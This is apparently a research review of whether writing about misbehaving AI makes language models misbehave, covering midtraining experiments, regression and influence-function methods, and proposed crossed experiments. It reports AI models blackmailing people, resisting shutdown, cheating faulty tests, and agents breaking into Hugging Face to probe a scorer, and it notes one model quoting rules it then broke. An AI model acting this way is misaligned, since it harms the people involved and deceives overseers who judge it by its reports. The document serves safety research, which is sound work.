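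Suppose, for illustration, that scores for models trained on the same data have a standard deviation of 4 points from run to run. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. Chance alone would often produce a change about as large as the increase from 45 to 51 percent. The drop from 45 to 31 percent would be about 2.5 standard deviations, and the drop to 9 percent more than 6. Only the effect of the alignment text would still be clearly larger than chance variation if the true standard deviation were twice as large.

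Tice and colleagues reply that other research has found language model training surprisingly stable from run to run. They also tested the models at several points during midtraining, which adds some information, but these tests follow the same run. The misalignment model became substantially less misaligned early in midtraining, although it was still training on the same proportion of misalignment text. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup that would explain this.

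The documents added after midtraining provide stronger evidence that negative text can have an effect. The models that received them all started from the same unfiltered model, so chance differences in pretraining cannot explain why their results differ. They had the same amount of extra training, yet one made misaligned choices 74 percent of the time and the other 1 percent. Random variation in the last billion tokens is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

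### What the filter removed

The filtered model is the only direct test of existing AI discourse, so the main claim about ordinary training data depends on it. But the blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents and 7.9 percent of the midtraining documents, far more than just those that predict AI misbehavior. It removed any document that mentioned large language models or an AI company, and many that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". It also flagged a news story about a robot that finds land mines, and a podcast transcript that contained an advertisement for a networking course and a remark about war between intelligent species.

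The researchers replaced the removed text with repeated documents from the remaining text, so the filtered model trained on less text about science, software and the military. It averaged 48 percent on tests of general ability, compared with 49 percent for the unfiltered model, so the filter did little general damage. But losing neutral and favorable text about AI, or text about technology in general, could also have changed its answers. A better comparison would remove the same amount of text about some other technology from another model's training data.

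The order of the options could also explain a small part of the gap. Small models often choose whichever option comes first, and the unfiltered model did so more than the others. Asking each question in both orders balances this bias but pulls the score toward 50 percent. If order alone determined a fifth of the unfiltered model's answers, a true rate of 31 percent would be measured as 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 31, or about 35 percent. That would explain 4 of the 14 points between the two models.

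### Documents written around the questions

The invented documents gave the models thousands of worked examples of situations like those in the test. Practice on these examples could improve a model's test results without changing its behavior more generally. Tice and colleagues kept the textbook questions separate to guard against this, and the alignment model did just as well on them. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same risks. Success on the textbook questions therefore shows that the effect extends to new questions of this kind, but it is little evidence about other behavior.

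Tice and colleagues also tried documents that were less similar to the test. During midtraining, they inserted stories in which AIs are good companions, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI. These stories improved the answers much less than the targeted documents did. The researchers acknowledge that this may be mainly because the targeted documents resemble the test, although the stories also contain a lot of plot and scenery.

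The targeted documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative. A model that reads them learns reasons for behaving well along with the prediction that AIs will do so. The experiment has no comparison in which people, rather than AIs, face the same choices and give the same reasons, so it is unclear whether the models learned what to expect of AIs or which of the two actions is better.

### Predicting a choice and making it

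In this test, researchers tell the model that it is an AI and ask which action it would take. Before post-training, a language model only continues text, so its answer may be a prediction of what an AI in such a passage would do. A model trained on thousands of stories about deceptive AIs is likely to predict deception, even if those stories would not change how it acts on a real task. This parallels perceptual bias, where an expectation changes the judgment of an outcome but not the outcome. It is as if Rosenthal and Jacobson had told teachers which children would bloom and then, instead of testing the children, had asked the teachers which ones they expected to do well.

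Tice and colleagues checked the questions in two ways. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. Models that the team had fine-tuned on harmful advice also scored much worse than before the fine-tuning. The questions therefore have clear right answers, and scores on them change with known misalignment. But a high score can reflect knowledge of how a misaligned AI would behave, since GPT-5.2 scored 99 percent by correctly describing such an AI, without becoming misaligned itself.

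The stronger reply is that predicting and acting are less separate in a language model than in a teacher. A language model acts as an assistant by continuing text in that role, so changing what it expects of the role may change what it does. The results after post-training support this, because large differences remained even after the models had learned to answer as assistants. However, the models were still choosing between two written options. Tice and colleagues say that their models were too weak for tests with long tasks and tools, and that the questions measure inclinations rather than the ability to act on them.

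### A test in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used a larger model and a wider range of tests. OpenAI trained three versions of a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One version read 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs, another read the same number about misbehaving AIs, and the third read neither. All three then had the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other problems, with no safety training that might have hidden the differences.

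As expected, the model that had read alignment documents did best on Tice's questions and the one that had read misalignment documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models were much better aligned overall.

The pattern did not extend to conversations. On most of these tests, the two models that had read documents about AI behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model that had read none. In a version of the blackmail scenario, the alignment documents helped more, but even the model that had read about misbehaving AIs did better than the model without added documents. This is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that models blackmail people because they have read stories about bad AIs. Claude's training data could still have had that effect, since OpenAI tested a different model with different text.

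If OpenAI had compared only alignment documents with no documents, it might have credited the improvement in conversations to favorable expectations. The results with misalignment documents ruled out that explanation for most of the tests. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made alignment more prominent to the model, and it also raises the possibility that they made the models better at recognizing tests. The comparison model also skipped this stage of training, so extra training on any text might have made some difference.

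The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests that gave them tasks to do, such as programming problems they could pass only by cheating. The company calls the experiments preliminary and notes that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. Still, the effect was clear on questions that resembled the documents but not on realistic tasks, as one would expect if the documents mainly changed how models answer that kind of question.

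### How easily later training overrides the documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied choices in an invented world, where the models' earlier reading could have less effect. The models assigned ships' crews to trading voyages. Some had read documents in which AI dispatchers follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and others had read documents in which the dispatchers maximize profit. The largest model had 110 billion parameters and read 190 million tokens of these documents.

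All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable one, so this training favored neither principle. When the principles later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose profit 92 percent of the time. What the models did in the task therefore depended on which behavior the documents had described.

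The effect was easy to undo. When the researchers replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2 percent, with cases that favored the opposite principle, the charter model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the profit model's rate of choosing profit fell to 46 percent. Planted expectations failed similarly with teachers who had known their students for weeks, because a little direct evidence outweighed what researchers had told them.

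In conversation, the model that had abandoned the charter still recited its rules and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as the model that followed them. The two models would have looked nearly identical on a test made up only of questions, although one followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the other 13 percent. This is direct evidence that a model's stated motives can differ from its behavior. Some models learned the task through reinforcement learning and reasoned before answering, and their written reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word before they chose the more profitable crew.

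Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the practice examples. Reading about the charter raised the largest model's use of those rules from 19 to 53 percent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 percent. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing an AI applying them. Like Tice's team, Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once, and they note that AI companies may have more effective methods.

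Other studies they review have had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that documents about the principles Claude should follow improved its behavior in tests that differed from its training, and that some of the improvement remained after reinforcement learning. In another 2026 study, Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but the benefits were weaker when models had to resist pressure.

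### How much of a model's behavior comes from AI discourse

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on how a finished model behaves and that post-training matters much more. The group, which forecasts AI development, points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Even if the group is right, pretraining still has some influence. Good behavior in ordinary use also does not show how a model would act in rare situations that post-training did not cover, which is where Anthropic found the blackmail.

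Some of Tice and colleagues' own figures support the argument about size. They also tested OLMo 3, an openly available model of similar size with more extensive post-training. It gave misaligned answers to 15 percent of the questions with matching documents, about the same as the 13 percent for the post-trained model that had alignment text throughout its training. OLMo 3 was trained without that special text, although it differs from Tice's models in many other ways.

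The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models is the best available estimate of the effect of ordinary AI discourse. It was 14 points before post-training. After post-training it was 4 points, or 10 when the prompt told the models that they were AI assistants. These gaps come from single training runs and measure only how the models answered questions, and the filter also removed much other text. Nobody has yet published such a comparison for a large commercial model trained from scratch with and without what people have written about AI.

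## Comparing existing AI models without an experiment

Only a developer could retrain a large commercial model without what people have written about AI, and doing so would be expensive. But companies have already released many models trained on text from different years, and researchers have tested them for the same kinds of misbehavior. Research on teachers made progress by applying path models and natural experiments to existing records. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of AI models, but it is possible to work out what it would have to measure and whether its estimates could be trusted.

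The experiments with invented documents did not require anyone to believe the documents' claims. For existing models, the expectations come from real people. The perceivers are the novelists, journalists and researchers who write about AI, and their expectations reach the target, the model, through its training text. These expectations can also affect the model through its developers, who read the same predictions and decide what to train it on. A warning about blackmail, for example, may lead them to add training against blackmail. The same prediction can therefore make a behavior more likely through the training text and less likely through the developers' response.

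### A regression across models and behaviors

Suppose researchers test several models (k) for several behaviors (j), such as blackmail, cheating on tests and sabotaging code. They could then estimate

M(k,j) = b·T(k,j) + d·I(k,j) + m(k) + v(j) + other causes

- M(k,j) is how often model k shows behavior j.
- T(k,j) is the amount of text predicting j that people published before model k's data cutoff, the date when its pretraining data end. Each tenfold increase counts as one unit, because the thousandth article probably matters less than the tenth.
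- I(k,j) is the training incentive, meaning how strongly model k's training rewarded j or something that leads to it.
- m(k) is a term for each model, and v(j) is a term for each behavior.

The model term removes whatever makes a model better or worse at everything, such as its size or the general quality of its safety training. The behavior term removes whatever makes a behavior common or rare in all models, such as how tempting the test is or how often people do the same thing in ordinary stories. Both are fixed effects, like those for students in the North Carolina study. The incentive term removes the effect of rewards that encouraged a behavior more in some models than in others. The coefficient b shows whether a behavior becomes more common, compared with a model's other behaviors, when people have written more about it.

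In an invented example, an older model blackmails in 10 percent of tests and cheats in 20 percent. A newer model blackmails in 18 percent and cheats in 22 percent. Between their training cutoffs, the amount of text predicting blackmail grew tenfold, while the amount predicting cheating stayed the same. Blackmail rose by 8 percentage points and cheating by 2. The regression's model term accounts for 2 points of each increase, as the amount by which the newer model is worse in general, and the regression attributes the other 6 points of the blackmail increase to the additional text. This is correct only if the incentive to blackmail did not grow faster than the incentive to cheat.

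Behaviors that few people predicted are as useful here as famous ones because they provide the comparison. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers. Novelists have probably written much less about machines that coach whistleblowers than about ones that resist shutdown.

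### Writers who predict from incentives

The main omitted variable is the incentive, because people often predict a behavior when they can see a reason for it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) reproduces a passage from a model's training data that makes such a prediction. Its author argues that a robot told only to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. If the author is right, a system trained to complete tasks will resist shutdown whether or not it has read the argument. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that researchers at Palisade similarly think such behavior may come partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, which mainly rewards the correct final answer.

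The behavior term removes the effect of an incentive that is equally strong in every model, but not of one that grew from one model to the next. If researchers cannot measure the incentive, the estimated effect of text is b + d·δ, as with any omitted variable, where δ is the increase in incentive associated with a tenfold increase in text after adjusting for the model and behavior terms. If each unit of incentive adds 12 points to the rate of blackmail (d = 12) and δ is 0.5, the error is 6 points. This would account for the whole effect in the example, even if no model had learned anything from the predictions.

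To measure the incentive directly, researchers would need to know how often a model could have earned rewards in training by misbehaving, which developers rarely publish. An outsider's guess would be a noisy control, so the estimate of b would still include some of the incentive's effect, just as it would with a noisy test of past achievement.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI safety researchers had written for years about systems that cheat to get a high score, so the break-in confirmed an existing fear. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluation organization METR, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding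 the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work.

An agent trained to earn passing grades has a reason to find out how the grader works, whatever it has read about AI. But reading could still have contributed, as it did when only the models that had read about Pangolin discovered the reward for answering in German. Agents that have read about tricking graders might likewise try it sooner. The finding about the agents' motive doesn't show whether reading contributed, because the motive could have arisen with or without it. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to investigate how training produced the motives behind serious incidents.

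### Text about earlier models

In the classroom studies, a test in June could not affect a belief from the previous September. AI models come in series, however, and people write about one model before developers train the next. After Fortune and other outlets covered Claude Opus 4's blackmail in May 2025, their articles became available as training text for later models. A later model built by similar methods might blackmail for the same reason that Opus 4 did, but its blackmail would appear in the regression as an effect of the articles.

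The direction of causation is just as unclear for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) observes that experts who discuss AI assistants tend to emphasize this weakness, and suggests that this emphasis is a key reason the weakness has been hard to remove. But experts may emphasize jailbreaks because developers have failed to stop them.

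Arbitrary details are better evidence of influence, because no incentive would produce them. A commenter on TurnTrout's post quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4, which describes an early version of the model that sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from Anthropic's own experiments on misaligned AI. The model is very unlikely to have come up with the name independently. Accounts of misbehavior can therefore affect what later models write, but this example doesn't show whether they make the models misbehave more often.

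### Developers who train against a prediction

Anthropic responded to the blackmail results by changing its safety training. Kutasov and colleagues report that it trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. Blackmail in the test disappeared as text about AI blackmail increased, so an analyst using a simple regression would conclude that predictions of blackmail prevent it.

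Warnings about AI blackmail may reduce it overall, even if training on them makes models more likely to blackmail. If ten times as much text raises the blackmail rate by 6 points through what the model reads, but also leads developers to reduce it by 20 points, the total effect is −14 points. That total is what matters when deciding whether to publish a warning. Someone deciding whether to filter training data needs the 6-point effect, and would have to control for the developers' response to estimate it.

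Training against a test can also make M a poor measure of the behavior. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, so in a regression on blackmail rates it would appear to have almost no misbehavior left. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

### Six histories instead of 96 observations

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study that tested 16 major models for resistance to shutdown. Testing that many models for six behaviors would produce 96 rates, which seems like a reasonable sample.

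The 96 values of T are not independent, though. Developers take much of their data from the same public web, so T depends mainly on the cutoff date, and two models with the same cutoff have nearly the same T for every behavior. In effect, the data contain six histories, one for each behavior, of how much people wrote about it. The model terms remove the growth that these histories share, which leaves little more than five independent comparisons. Testing more models would add little, so researchers would need to test more behaviors.

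Another difficulty is that the shutdown tests gave the models no harmless way to preserve their goals. The behavior term removes the effect of this design if that effect is the same for every model, but not if newer models are more likely to recognize the situation as a test.

Most large developers also do not disclose their training data. Researchers would have to estimate T from public web archives, without knowing what each company had filtered out or repeated. Even small errors in these estimates matter, because the model and behavior terms remove most of the real variation in T. If 10 percent of the variation in the estimates is noise, and the two sets of terms explain 80 percent of the total variation but none of the noise, then half of the remaining variation is noise, and the estimate of b would be only half its true size.

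### Text published too late to be read

A model cannot learn in pretraining from text published after its data cutoff. Such text should therefore not predict the model's behavior once the regression controls for earlier text. This placebo check resembles the future-teacher test in North Carolina.

The table shows how well the check could work by giving the standardized coefficients a researcher would find in two hypothetical cases. Both assume that the amounts of text before and after the cutoff correlate at 0.8, since people keep writing about the same topics. In the first case, the earlier text influences models and incentives do not matter. In the second, the text has no influence, and both amounts of text follow the same incentive equally closely.

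| Regression | Text before the cutoff | Text after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Influence only, each amount by itself | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Incentive only, each amount by itself | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Influence only, both amounts together | 0.30 | 0 |
| Incentive only, both amounts together | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Later text predicts misbehavior in both worlds when it is in the regression by itself, so a researcher who tested it that way would wrongly reject a real influence. The check separates the two worlds when both amounts are in the regression. But it would need about 700 independent observations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the coefficient of 0.17, and existing models provide far fewer. A placebo estimate close to zero would therefore provide little reassurance.

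The check also needs to be limited to text published between the cutoff and the release. Once a company releases a model, people write about what it does, so later text will predict the model's behavior for that reason alone. Even before the release, developers are still training the model and can act on what they read. For example, Anthropic pretrained Haiku 4.5 before it published the blackmail study, so the model could not have learned about the test from that publication during pretraining. The company's findings still reached the model through similar scenarios that Anthropic used in later training.

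Cutoff dates are more useful for ruling out a particular source. Anthropic also pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 before publishing the study, so the model could not have known the scenario, as Kutasov and colleagues note. When it misbehaved in the test, it was not imitating reports about the test, although it could have been imitating older stories.

### When a publisher withdraws its archive

A natural experiment would need something that changes the amount of text predicting a behavior for reasons unrelated to training incentives. For example, a newspaper might win a copyright case and force developers to leave its archive out of the training data for future models. The judge's decision would have nothing to do with whether training rewards blackmail. If the archive contained many articles predicting blackmail and few predicting cheating, its removal would be an instrument for the difference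 in the amount of text predicting each.

The effect of removing an archive is probably too small to measure. Suppose a tenfold increase in text predicting blackmail raises the blackmail rate by 6 points. Removing an archive that holds 5 percent of that text would lower the rate by 0.13 points. Even removing half of the text would lower it by only 1.8 points, less than half of the 4-point standard deviation between training runs in the earlier illustration. Other websites would also keep copies and summaries of the archive's articles.

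Losing the newspaper's archive would also remove a great deal of ordinary reporting, which could change the model in other ways. Comparing behaviors within the same model removes any change that affects them all equally. It would not help with a change that affects some behaviors more than others, as could happen if the model had learned about human blackmail from the newspaper's crime coverage.

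An online forum devoted to AI safety would contain a larger share of the relevant text. One commenter on TurnTrout's post argues that people who run such sites should try to stop AI companies from collecting their pages. If several sites did this at different times, researchers could compare models trained before and after. But if a site owner acted because a new model had behaved alarmingly, the timing would depend on the behavior being studied.

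### Tracing an output back to documents

Training-data attribution avoids comparisons between companies' models. It estimates how one model's output would change if a particular document had been added to its training data or left out. Retraining the model for every document would be impossible, so researchers use approximations. The best known is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s:

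influence of document z on output f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L(z) is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the document, and ∇L(z) is how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the formula has a minus sign. ∇f is how the probability of the output changes with each parameter. H describes how the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters change, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to changes that would make the model worse at predicting the rest of the training set. A document has a large positive influence if training on it moves the parameters in directions that make the output more likely.

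Before 2023, researchers had applied this method only to models with up to 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues found an approximation that needed less computation and applied it to models with up to 52 billion. One output they studied was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages included one about Anglican bishops and one about a coalition government, whose only connection to the output was shared words such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the passages shared the theme of wanting to go on living. Besides the scene with HAL and the man facing a snake, they included an account of chronic illness written as an argument between parts of the body.

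The passage about the coffee robot was influential for another output, in which the assistant said it wanted power and resources. This passage does concern AI, but it contains both a prediction and the reason for it, so an influence score cannot show whether the model learned what AIs do or learned an argument for doing it.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that the models were probably imitating similar behavior in their training data rather than planning. They call the evidence weak, because if a model had learned to plan from very many examples, no single document would stand out. The ranking of pretraining documents also can't rule out that the behavior came from reinforcement learning, because they examined only the pretrained models and some document always ranks first. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

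### How far to trust the scores

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because changes in a model's parameters do not always correspond to changes in its behavior. More recent results are better, at least for small data sets. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45 percent of its answers to other questions were then misaligned. They removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, using 12 training runs for each version. Removing examples at random made almost no difference. Removing the most influential ones lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential ones raised it to almost 55 percent.

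This is causal evidence, because the researchers retrained the model to check the scores, but scores computed from one model worked less well for choosing examples for another. Tracing influence is also much harder in pretraining than with a few thousand examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes an exact calculation that predicts the effect of changing the training data almost perfectly, but it requires working backward through the entire training run for each output. Methods that need less computation have had mixed results. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), simple word matching does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

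Even exact influence scores depend on how influence is defined and measured. In experiments with a small image classifier, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculated influence exactly and still got different rankings when an example was removed instead of given more weight, or when the model's behavior was measured differently. For shutdown, the documents that make the exact wording of a particular refusal more likely may differ from those that make the model refuse rather than agree. Researchers who want to blame a certain kind of text therefore have some room to choose a method that supports that conclusion, a risk raised in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026).

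The question about AI discourse also concerns a whole body of text. If 10,000 documents make the same prediction, removing all of them may change the model a great deal even though removing one may change nothing. *GRASP* (2026) therefore tries to estimate the effect of removing groups of pretraining documents instead of searching for individual influential ones.

Anthropic could apply such a method to its own claim, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, that the blackmail came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The published evidence is less direct. In one study, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test of research sabotage when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had become attached to the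 name, and that without the name the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It does not show which pretraining texts were responsible. A more direct test would estimate the combined influence of stories about machines that fight shutdown and compare it with that of stories about people who blackmail others to keep their jobs. Researchers could also replace the machines in the first group of stories with people and measure how much of the influence remained.

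## Varying expectation and incentive separately in AI models

Among already released models, predictions and incentives tend to be correlated, but an experimenter can vary them independently. The experimenter gives some models, or one model in some conversations, text saying that AI systems do a certain thing. With or without this text, the task sometimes rewards the behavior and sometimes doesn't. This makes four groups, arranged like those in the balanced placebo study of alcohol.

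### An invented example

Suppose an AI system keeps the records for a network of river gauges. When a gauge fails, the system should report the gap, but it could copy the previous day's reading instead. The incentive is a score that depends on how complete the records are; without it, gaps carry no penalty. The expectation comes from documents describing AI record keepers that copy old readings. The table gives invented rates of copying.

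| | No incentive | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| No expectation | 2% | 20% |
| Expectation | 5% | 32% |

The expectation adds 3 percentage points without the incentive and 12 with it, or 7.5 on average. The incentive adds 18 points without the expectation and 27 with it, or 22.5 on average. The interaction, which is the amount by which one factor changes the effect of the other, is 12 − 3 = 9 points. In this example, reading about the behavior has a larger effect when the model has something to gain from the behavior.

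That conclusion depends on the scale. The expectation multiplies copying by 2.5 without the incentive but by only 1.6 with it, so the interaction has the opposite sign when measured in ratios. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. Percentage points are better if the concern is how many false records there will be.

Suppose a forecaster studies the scoring rule and predicts that it will make AI systems copy readings far more often. She is right, because the top row shows the rate rising from 2 to 20 percent even if no model reads her forecast. If models do read it, the rate is 32 percent. Her forecast then accounts for 12 of the 32 percentage points, although her reasoning about the incentive was correct. If she had predicted exactly 20 percent, publishing the forecast would have made it wrong.

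When predictions follow incentives, we can observe only the top left and bottom right groups, which differ by 30 points. The incentive alone accounts for 18 of these points and the expectation alone for 3. The other 9 arise only when both are present, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

### Controls

If the experiment used blackmail, every model's pretraining data would already contain predictions of it, even in the "no expectation" groups. Using a behavior that nobody has discussed in connection with AI avoids this problem, but the results may not carry over to famous behaviors. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that documents could give a model a new association, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. Similar documents failed to break the association between reward hacking and general misbehavior, which the model had probably learned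 in pretraining. An experiment on an undiscussed behavior, such as one involving river gauges, might therefore overstate how much new text would change what a model does in a blackmail test.

The documents also explain how to copy readings and suggest that copying is common. To separate the effect of this information from the effect of an expectation about AI, another group of models should read an equal amount of text in which human record keepers copy readings. If both groups copy equally often, the models have learned about copying rather than about AI.

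In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) built four closely matched sets of documents from the same 1,625 situations in which people use AI chatbots. The sets had the same tasks, settings and kinds of document, and differed only in the users' main motive, which was to help others, exploit others, pursue their own legitimate goals or just finish the task. The researchers trained three copies of a model on each set. The copies trained on documents about exploitative users became less trusting, especially of people. When shown a record of ten unfair exchanges, they sent an average of $0.08 out of $10 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Training on text about misaligned AI produced a different pattern of beliefs and behavior, so the effects depended on whom the documents described.

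Experimenters also have to keep descriptions separate from instructions, because instructions can have very large effects. In *CheatBench* (2026), the reminder "Don't cheat!" lowered GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score across ten kinds of task from 47.4 to 2.8 percent, but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9 to 58.9 percent. If a prompt says that AI systems usually copy old readings, a model might treat the statement as permission, and the experiment would then measure obedience.

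Showing an AI agent that cheating was approved also changes expectation and incentive together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which agents saw a record of a teammate's cheating that was labeled as accepted, labeled as rejected, or left unlabeled. From a record labeled as accepted, an agent learns both that others cheat and that cheating gets accepted. An unlabeled record comes closer to changing only the expectation.

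The outcome measure should be what the model does in the task. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), five models said how willing they were to take shortcuts in 200 written dilemmas, then worked on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Across 15 combinations of model and pressure, the correlation between stated willingness and actual cheating was only 0.30, which could easily be due to chance.

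Even a model's specific forecasts can predict its choices poorly. In one of Kumar and colleagues' games, the model could send money to a chatbot user who had treated ten earlier partners generously. Models that had read about exploitative users and models that had read about helpful ones both expected to get back about $15 if they sent everything, but the first group sent $3.70 on average and the second about $8.60. Studies therefore need to measure a model's behavior as well as check its beliefs.

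Copied readings are easy to count by comparing files. When graders must judge the outcome, they should not know which group a transcript came from. Removing the prompt from the transcript may not be enough to hide the group, because a model that has read about AI record keepers may mention them while it works.

### How many training runs

If the expectation comes from training text, the unit of assignment is the training run. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of Δ points between two conditions, researchers need approximately

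runs per condition = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs on the same data. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5 percent, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance of detection. Detecting a difference of 6 points takes about 4 runs per condition if σ is 3 points (15.7 × 9 / 36) and about 11 if σ is 5 points (15.7 × 25 / 36).

Each full run took Tice and colleagues 20,000 GPU-hours, so two conditions would take 160,000 GPU-hours with 4 runs each or 440,000 with 11. Detecting a difference half as large, 3 points, would take four times as many GPU-hours. The formula also slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because it treats σ as known. Researchers who estimate σ from the same few runs would need about 5 or 12 runs per condition, instead of 4 or 11.

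Varying the incentive need not require more runs. If the incentive is part of the test, researchers can give every trained model both versions of the task. If it is part of reinforcement learning, they can duplicate each pretrained model and reward copying in only one of the two. Training all four groups from scratch would take much more compute. Detecting an interaction of 6 points would require twice as many runs per group as detecting a simple difference of 6 points, and there would be twice as many groups, so the total would be 640,000 or 1.76 million GPU-hours.

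### What late-stage training saves and gives up

Researchers can avoid most of this computation by starting from one pretrained model and adding the documents at the end. Tice and colleagues did this with an extra billion tokens after 550 billion tokens of ordinary training. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, each late run takes about 36 GPU-hours, and all 22 runs in the more demanding case take about 800 GPU-hours instead of 440,000.

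Results probably also vary less between late runs, since they share everything the model learned before those runs began. How much less depends on the outcome. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), three training runs of the same Llama model gave nearly equal estimates of one effect on how the model expressed needs, from −12.5 to −13.1. Estimates of another effect on the same measure ranged from −3.9 to −7.9, so a researcher with only one run could have reported either −3.9 or −7.9.

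This saving limits what the experiment can show, because all the late runs inherit the same pretraining, including whatever people had already written about AI. The experiment can only estimate the effect of additional text, and it can't show whether another pretrained model would respond the same way. Researchers could reduce this second problem by starting late runs from two or three separately pretrained models.

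The misalignment text in Tice and colleagues' experiment did lasting harm only when it appeared late in training. A large effect from late documents is therefore good evidence that text can influence behavior, but poor evidence about the effect of text scattered through the web.

### Telling a model in the prompt

Researchers can put an expectation in a prompt without training the model. The coding experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cost $14.23. Researchers can randomize each conversation, so they can easily collect hundreds of observations per condition. The results describe how a model responds to a message in its prompt, which may differ from how it responds to text it was trained on.

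In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 420 teams of three AI agents coding tasks with a faulty test. One task asked for a program that identifies leap years, but a test wrongly required it to accept 1900. Under the instructions, work would be accepted only if it passed every test, so all the agents had an incentive to cheat. A scripted teammate then said it had cheated and that "everyone does it", said it had reported the problem and left the test failing, or said nothing.

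Agents cheated 66.2 percent of the time after the message about cheating, 55.7 percent after the honest one and 62.9 percent when the teammate was silent. Compared with silence, the first message raised cheating by only 3.3 points and the second lowered it by 7.2. These averages include some models that almost always cheated, whose rates could hardly rise, and some that almost never did, whose rates could hardly fall. The effects came from the models in between. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 percent claimed that cheating was normal when the teammate had said so, compared with 3.4 percent when the teammate was silent.

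The first message combined an expectation with an example and a technique, because the teammate also explained how it had passed the test. To isolate the expectation, the teammate could say that agents usually cheat on such tasks without saying what it did itself. Ozer and colleagues' experiment also covers only the incentive column of the crossed design. Adding tasks that agents could pass honestly would show whether the message leads them to cheat when they have nothing to gain.

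Half of the teams also read that a human auditor reviewed their chat, which hinted at distrust. These teams broke the rule against discussing their tasks about twice as often as the other teams.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) tested trust and distrust more directly, using a simplified version of the blackmail scenario. In each trial, the model read a neutral description of the company, a message saying that its colleagues had valued its judgment for 18 months, or a message saying that colleagues doubted the reliability of AI. The table shows how often each model used blackmail or other coercion in 200 trials per condition.

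| Model | Neutral | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Trust cut coercion by more than half in Gemini, but distrust did not increase it. The small increases in Grok-4 and Claude could be due to chance. If being expected to behave badly were enough to cause bad behavior, distrust should have had a clearer effect in Gemini, where coercion had plenty of room to increase.

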